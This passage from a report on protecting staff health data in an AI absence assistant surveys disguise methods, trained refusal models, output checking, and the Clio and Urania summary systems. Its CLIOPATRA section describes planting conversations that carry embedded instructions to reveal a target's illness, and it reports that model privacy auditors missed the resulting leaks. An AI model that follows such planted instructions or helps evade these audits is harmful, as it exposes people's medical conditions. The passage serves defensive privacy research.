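A further test of 21,600 sessions with GPT-5.4 nano as the agent produced similar accuracy. The model only had to call the noise program and report the numbers, and it had no formatting failures. Anshumaan and colleagues assumed that the agent would identify every sensitive value correctly. They did not test free text, data from several users that must be protected together, or agents that decide for themselves what to disclose.

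### The same numbers in sixteen prompts

Stored values also worked better than fresh disguises in a study of business data published in November 2026. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, considered a small firm that repeatedly asks a cloud model for advice about its prices and costs. Before sending each prompt, the firm disguises the numbers. The researchers tested four methods:

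- multiplying every amount in the prompt by the same secret number;
- multiplying each amount by a different secret number;
- replacing the amounts with random ones in the same order of size;
- adding noise with the published code for a program called Preempt.

Real firms keep their costs secret, so the researchers created artificial firms with profit margins based on public statistics. The attacker was the company running the cloud model. It knew how each disguise worked, had typical prices and margins for each industry, and could link all the prompts from one firm. A guess at the unit cost counted as correct if it was within 10%, and a guess at the profit margin if it was within five percentage points. The table gives one result for each method when the firm drew new secret numbers or noise for every prompt:

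| Disguise | What the attacker guessed | Correct after 1 prompt | Correct after 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret multiplier | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Separate multipliers | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Same order of size | Profit margin | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Preempt, ε = 2 | Profit margin | 18.9% | 51.1% |

Without seeing any of the firm's numbers, the attacker would have guessed 15.0% of unit costs and 20.0% of margins correctly. Several of these results would therefore have looked safe in a test with one prompt.

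Using a new secret for each prompt can help the attacker, because the same price is then scaled by a different multiplier between 0.1 and 10 each time. If one prompt shows a price as $10, the true price must be between $1 and $100. If the next shows it as $300, the true price must also be between $30 and $3,000, which leaves only $30 to $100. After 16 prompts, the top of the remaining range is typically only about 1.7 times the bottom.

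Using the same secret every time prevents this. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on both versions of the third disguise. As the number of prompts rose from 1 to 16, the share of correct guesses of the margin rose from 23.9% to 53.9% with new secrets, but only to 24.4% with a reused one. They also prove that if the firm reuses a secret and its numbers don't change, all its prompts together reveal no more than a single disguised copy of every number it has shown.

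That single copy can still reveal profit margins. In one example, a jacket has a price of $104.03 and a unit cost of $90.01. The prompt multiplies both by the same number and shows $195.47 and $169.13. The profit margin is 13.5% in both cases, so the attacker can calculate it without knowing the multiplier. This disguise revealed every margin in the first prompt.

The study also found a weakness in Preempt's published code, which chooses the range of possible outputs based on the private value. An output of 2 is possible if the true value is 99 but not if it is 100, so the code gives no finite privacy guarantee for that pair of values. An employer therefore needs to check the code as well as the proof. Li and colleagues suggest fixing the range in advance and storing one noisy copy of each number, but they did not test these changes.

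Most of the attacks still worked when the firm's numbers changed by around 5% between prompts. The experiments did not include a reused secret with changing numbers, and the proof doesn't cover this case. Absence records change often, so an employer can't assume that one stored disguise will remain safe after each update.

### Training a model to refuse

In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge whether a question is safe, whereas the methods so far disguise or withhold information by a fixed rule. Their system translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Before answering, the model considers the structure of the database, the earlier questions and SQL queries, the new question and a list of rules in plain language. One rule might be that nobody may learn which named students have a learning disability. If a user asks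 for the names of all the students and then for the names of those without a disability, the model should refuse the second question.

Liu and colleagues created training data by having Llama-3-70B write series of queries that followed nine attack patterns and would together reveal protected information. They made harmless versions by changing a query that the attack depended on. Another model wrote explanations of why each series was safe or unsafe and how to write the SQL. The final stage of training rewarded answers that got both the safety judgement and the SQL right.

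The researchers then measured how often the model correctly judged a question to be safe or unsafe:

| Model | Liu and colleagues' own test | SecureSQL, an earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before training | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3-8B after training | 84.6% | 64.4% |

Training made a small model better than a much larger one, but the result on SecureSQL is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The first test came from the same process as the training data, with some manual changes, so it probably overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The two tests also contain different kinds of question, which may explain part of the gap.

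The model recognised 96% of complement queries, the type of attack that most resembles differencing and one of the types it handled best. But a manager can keep rewording a question. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the manager would have about an even chance of getting an answer within 17 attempts. Real attempts would not be fully independent, so the model might reject all of them or miss one particular wording every time.

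In Liu and colleagues' task, the model decides whether to refuse without access to the data. This has the same advantage as simulatable auditing, since a refusal cannot depend on whether Ruth is ill. However, the model also has no information showing that she is the only person over 60 in Department A, so it might allow a pair of questions that looks harmless in most departments but exposes someone in this one. A query auditor avoids this by checking who is in each group.

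### Learned refusals and formal guarantees

PIMENTO, a system from September 2026, turns text into tables and answers questions about them under differential privacy, which is a formal guarantee rather than a learned judgement. The guarantee covers any series of questions within the privacy budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of.

PIMENTO's drawback is that its noise would make counts unreliable for a group as small as Department A, whereas SafeNLIDB can give exact results for the questions it answers. PIMENTO is better suited to questions about large collections of documents, such as how many of 50,000 sick notes mention back pain.

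Turning text into tables also requires a program to decide which documents concern the same person, a problem that ordinary databases do not have. If the program lists Ruth's sick notes under her full name and her emails under a nickname, it may treat her as two people. A guarantee of ε for each of them would then allow a total privacy loss of 2ε for Ruth. Errors in reading the documents can also make the answers less accurate than the noise alone would.

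A model trained to refuse is more flexible than a privacy budget, because it can apply a plain-language rule to an unforeseen question. But its test results cover only the attacks that were tried. An employer could use both, with the model rejecting obvious attacks and the budget limiting the damage from those it misses, though only the budget would provide a guarantee.

### How the designs compare

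The table compares the designs on the three questions that matter most for the absence assistant. The usefulness figures come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Does protection hold against any series of questions? | Does it cover free text? | How much usefulness is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMP | No | Yes, but only details the detector recognises | Not measured |
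| PlanTwin | No guarantee against identification from the descriptions | It replaces text with fixed categories | Plan quality of 0.808, against 0.843 with full files |
| RootGuard | Yes, for numbers that don't change, at the level of the stored noise | No | Average error of 7.8% in medical indices at ε = 0.1 |
| Reusing a secret disguise | Yes, up to what one disguised copy reveals | No | Not measured |
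| SafeNLIDB | No | It accepts questions in free text but answers from a database | 15–36% wrong decisions, including missed attacks and needless refusals |
| PIMENTO | Yes, within the privacy budget | Yes, after turning it into tables | Noise in the answers |

Of these systems, PlanTwin relies most on the classical methods. It generalises every description and suppresses further details when the budget runs out, but it also needs a separate account for each file. SafeNLIDB suppresses whole answers, but it also needs a history of questions and a trained judge. In this respect it resembles the agents that pooled their records and voted on whether to answer. CAMP suppresses a few items but mostly uses false substitutes, which require a register of earlier details and a way to restore the original names. RootGuard and PIMENTO use noise instead.

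Only the designs that use noise or a secret disguise offer a guarantee against any series of questions. RootGuard and a reused disguise protect against repeated questions by answering everything from one stored version. The noise or disguise determines how much that version reveals, and storing it ensures that further questions reveal nothing more. Suppression and generalisation can also have this second protection, as in the coarse file that Sweeney suggested. PlanTwin lacks it because its program keeps access to the full files and can reveal new details until the budget runs out.

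None of the designs in the table offers a comparable guarantee for an assistant that reads the original sick notes and emails and describes them in its own words.

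## How systems in use apply group-size rules and output checks

Health services and statistical offices already let outsiders analyse confidential records about individuals, often in trusted research environments. These are secure computer systems where approved researchers can work with the records but can't take anything out until trained staff have checked it. The staff may take days to decide what can be released, whereas the absence assistant has to decide in seconds what a manager may hear.

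Many of these environments follow the Five Safes. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation* (2023), from a UK project on the semi-automated checking of research outputs, describes these principles. Researchers are trained and accredited (safe people), their work must benefit the public (safe projects), the environment controls access (safe settings), the records use codes instead of names (safe data), and staff check all results before release (safe outputs). Group-size rules are part of safe outputs. An employer who copied only those rules would leave out most of the protection, since managers don't have this training and already know the people in the records.

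Two staff members usually check each output. This should take minutes, but SACRO found that researchers in some environments can wait ten days because of the volume of requests.

### What the software checks

SACRO's answer was a program that takes a first look. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe how it works. Researchers put "acro" in front of their usual command for a table or a regression, and the program runs the command and tests the result. Each environment can change the default limits:

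| What the program tests | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Contributors to a table cell | At least 10 |
| Share of the two largest contributors in a total | Less than 90% |
| Sum of all contributions except the three largest | At least 10% of the largest |
| Observations minus estimated coefficients in a regression | At least 10 |
| Highest or lowest value in a subgroup | Not released |

The second and third rules concern dominance, where one contributor makes up so much of a total that it reveals their figure. Suppose the company's twelve staff took 100 days of sick leave, of which Ruth took 80, one colleague 12, another 3 and the remaining nine people 5 between them. The total passes the first rule because it covers twelve people, but the colleague who took 12 days can subtract them and conclude that Ruth took at most 88. The total fails both dominance rules because the two largest contributors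 account for 92% of it and the nine smallest took 5 days between them, less than a tenth of Ruth's 80.

Unlike the company's group-of-three rule, the minimum of ten applies to the number in each cell, so the program would flag the count of three ill people even though the question covers all twelve staff. Whether a cell is blank then depends on how many people are ill, so a reader who knows the rule can tell from a blank cell that the number is below ten.

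A pass means only that an output has met the minimum standard, and a person still decides whether to release it. Some decisions depend on context that the program lacks. For example, a zero in a table reveals something about everyone in a region if it shows that nobody there earns more than a certain amount, but it reveals nothing if it shows that nobody born without a particular organ has cancer of that organ. Researchers can also ask for an exception to a limit, but they have to show that the output is safe and important and explain why the case is exceptional. Staff told SACRO that the most common reasons for such requests were small numbers and differencing.

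### Comparing an output with earlier ones

Within one table, the program can remove the withheld cells from the data before it calculates the totals, so nobody can recover them by subtraction. It does not check for differencing across tables, so it would not detect that a second table with the full totals undoes this protection.

Preen and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Environments often have no clear or complete rules for such comparisons. The program also tests each result as a researcher produces it, whereas a comparison requires somebody to find the relevant earlier outputs and supply more information about them. Older programs such as tauArgus can protect linked tables, but somebody has to describe every table first. Preen and colleagues think this effort can be worthwhile for an office that produces the same tables repeatedly, but not for researchers whose questions keep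 changing.

Human checkers therefore have to catch differencing themselves. Managers' questions to an assistant change at least as often as researchers' do, and no checker could compare hundreds of chat replies a day with all the earlier ones. Query auditing would be easier to automate for a single small staff list, because a program can determine exactly whom each question covers.

### AI models in research environments

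Some environments still keep most AI models out. UK LLC, which links data from long-running population studies, updated its policy on 21 May 2026 to bar researchers from bringing pre-trained models into its environment or taking any AI model out. They may use AI methods inside if these are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe. Projects already under way must apply again to add AI models, because UK LLC treats them as a novel or contentious method. It expects to relax the rules on what researchers may bring in as the risks become clearer.

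A 2026 guest article for DARE UK, a programme that develops research data infrastructure, argues for more openness and suggests that environments offer models that run locally and send nothing to an outside company. Its authors, mostly from University College London, tested such models on turning raw survey answers into 102 variables, a task that had taken experienced researchers thousands of lines of code. The best models succeeded up to 87.9% of the time, and the authors think that several specialised agents might do better. Smaller models often wrote code that ran but gave wrong results. The test measured accuracy, not disclosure, and the article does not represent DARE UK's policy.

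An agent of this kind would work for a researcher inside the environment, and staff would still check what left the environment. Protecting privacy would be much easier for this agent than for the absence assistant, whose replies go straight to the people it must keep secrets from.

A model trained on confidential records needs a separate check before release, because it may have memorised some of them. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations and sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the harm it could do. One option is to keep the model behind a restricted query system, which would again have to account for what combined answers could reveal.

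### Clio's four layers

Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant Claude, has more in common with the absence assistant. A language model reads private text and writes descriptions of it for others. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
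3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

The first and third layers generalise, and the other two suppress. The second layer counts accounts as well as conversations, so one heavy user cannot form a group alone. Tamkin and colleagues thought k-anonymity and differential privacy were hard to apply to such rich descriptions, so they relied on several imperfect layers and tested the result. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. They defined private information to include anything that could identify a small group, such as a 15-person business.

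In 2026 Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to three outside research groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations and Claude answered them. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that staff read every group description before release. Anthropic also gave the descriptions to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to re-identify users and failed. The laboratory did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

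According to the appendix, readers can sometimes recover a suppressed count. If a group has 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must have high frustration. Complementary suppression solves this problem in printed tables. Anthropic counts recovering a suppressed count as a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or organisation.

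Subtracting one study's results from another's is harder because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. Anthropic says it would reconsider the risk if several studies used the same sample. The absence assistant cannot use fresh samples because managers ask about the same twelve people every week.

### Filling a group with invented conversations

A minimum group size protects someone only if the rest of the group are real people. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when an attacker supplies the others, using their own copy of Clio with a minimum of 50 conversations per group. The attacker planted conversations that were likely to join the target's group and contained instructions to reveal the target's illness. The group then reached the minimum with only one genuine conversation in it.

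The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, each tested among 1,000 real ones on other subjects. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing without Clio's output. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description clearly matched, named a disease in 17% of cases and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy that ran on Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not designed for.

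With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker's success rate fell from 26% among 1,000 genuine conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even 2% is a serious failure for the people affected, because the attacker knows the answer is right.

Clio's fourth layer, a privacy audit by a model, did not catch these leaks. Annamalai and colleagues had models audit 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. The models flagged none of them and gave the best possible privacy score to more than half. The models' explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common information. The audits missed what the details revealed together, as an assistant does when it checks each reply separately.

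The copy was easier to attack than the real system in some respects. It filtered groups only by the number of conversations, whereas an attacker on the real system would also need enough accounts. Nobody read the copy's descriptions before the attacker saw them. Annamalai and colleagues designed a disguised version of the attack to get past human reviewers, but they didn't test it on any.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned whether an attacker could exploit it in practice. In its appendix, Anthropic says planting conversations is possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know,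 could learn a study's design in advance. They accept that an attack might require millions of conversations, but cite reports that malicious users already send that many.

Neither side claims that the group-size rule would protect someone from an attacker who could fill the rest of their group with invented people. They disagree about how hard that would be. A manager cannot easily invent colleagues, but one who already knows the health of everyone in a group except one person has the same advantage.

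### Urania's noisy keywords

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) produces similar summaries with differential privacy, replacing the steps that could leak private details. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the size of each group before discarding small ones. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. Because that model receives no conversations, the privacy guarantee covers whatever it writes.

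The noise removes much of the detail. The table shows what share of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total ε is the sum of the budgets for the separate steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting that added noise to 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting gives a weak formal guarantee, because its total ε is 5, the same total that left Ruth almost no protection over ten questions. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so someone who discusses an illness in ten conversations has less protection.

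Model judges preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones in 62–70% of comparisons. Both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average when a model rated them separately, so the preference is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good. Its shorter, more general summaries may have fitted the sampled conversations only slightly better.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania, using Claude models. When the cautious attacker named a disease, it was right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put a random disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer rely on it. Both settings give too little privacy for normal use, and the researchers chose them mainly to allow comparison with Clio's auditor.

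Urania has since been used beyond test data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), published in November, used it to study what people ask Google's image generator, Nano Banana, to make. Noise works well for studying broad trends among very many users. The US order against noise in official statistics does not affect such work, because it applies only to two government agencies.

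### What European regulators ask

European Union data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that publishes summaries or counts may want to treat them as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026. The final text may differ from the draft, on which consultation closed on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation*.

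The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three tests:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person that depends on the data.

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If they fail one, the organisation has to examine whether anybody could identify a person. The first test resembles k-anonymity with k = 2, but it covers every attribute in a record, not only those listed as quasi-identifiers. The third can catch a group whose members all share the protected attribute. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody gave the company culture more than 3 out of 5. The manager sees no individual answers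 but now knows that every member of the team is critical of the culture.

The guidelines also cover combinations of results. In another example, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows six engineers, five of whom form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both reports can calculate that the sixth earns €70,000. The EDPB adds that such inferences may start from the answers of query systems, so an employer assessing the answer "one" must consider that the manager has already received the answer "two".

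This means that a series of answers counts as a whole in principle, but the draft does not say how to keep track of the series, how long to remember earlier answers or when to stop. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the draft also does not mention differential privacy, although its test for inference similarly compares results with and without one person's records.

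Anonymity also depends on who receives the data. If only some people can see the internal report on engineers, the report fails the inference test only for them. But the EDPB also takes into account information that someone could reasonably get from a third party, so managers who can easily ask one another would probably be treated as having heard each other's answers. According to the draft, AI agents are likely to make combining information in this way easier.

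Much of what the absence assistant says could never meet the guidelines, because it is about an identifiable person. For example, "Ruth is on approved leave" is personal data however vague the reason given, so data protection law applies to it. The guidelines can help the employer only with counts and other general statements.

### Few reported leaks, or few people looking

SACRO describes outputs as the least risky of the Five Safes. It recommends that environments monitor the errors of human and automated checkers, which suggests that error figures were not routinely available in 2023. Leaks through differencing are especially easy to miss because each table looks normal, and a person who subtracts one from another has no reason to report it.

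The Clio evaluations are better evidence because someone checked for leaks, but they have limits. If each of the 5,000 conversations in the first evaluation had been an independent test, finding no leak would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with leaks in up to about 0.06% of conversations, or 150 in a study of 250,000. The Imperial College laboratory examined the published results of particular studies and did not plant conversations, so its failure to identify anyone is not evidence about the attack that worked on the copy.

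Brännvall and colleagues argue that a failed attack may mean only that the attack was too weak. In their example, a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand would normally raise one false alarm when it examines 1,000 records, and a few real leaks would hardly stand out. They want testers to validate their methods first on data with known leaks and report the smallest leak each method can detect.

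Before letting managers use an assistant, an employer could test it on a fictional staff list with invented illnesses, letting testers ask as many questions as they like and counting how many illnesses they work out. To check the testers themselves, the employer could also give them an assistant with a known weakness, such as one whose only safeguard is the group-of-three rule. If they failed to find Ruth's illness there, their failure to find any through the real assistant would be weak evidence that it is safe.
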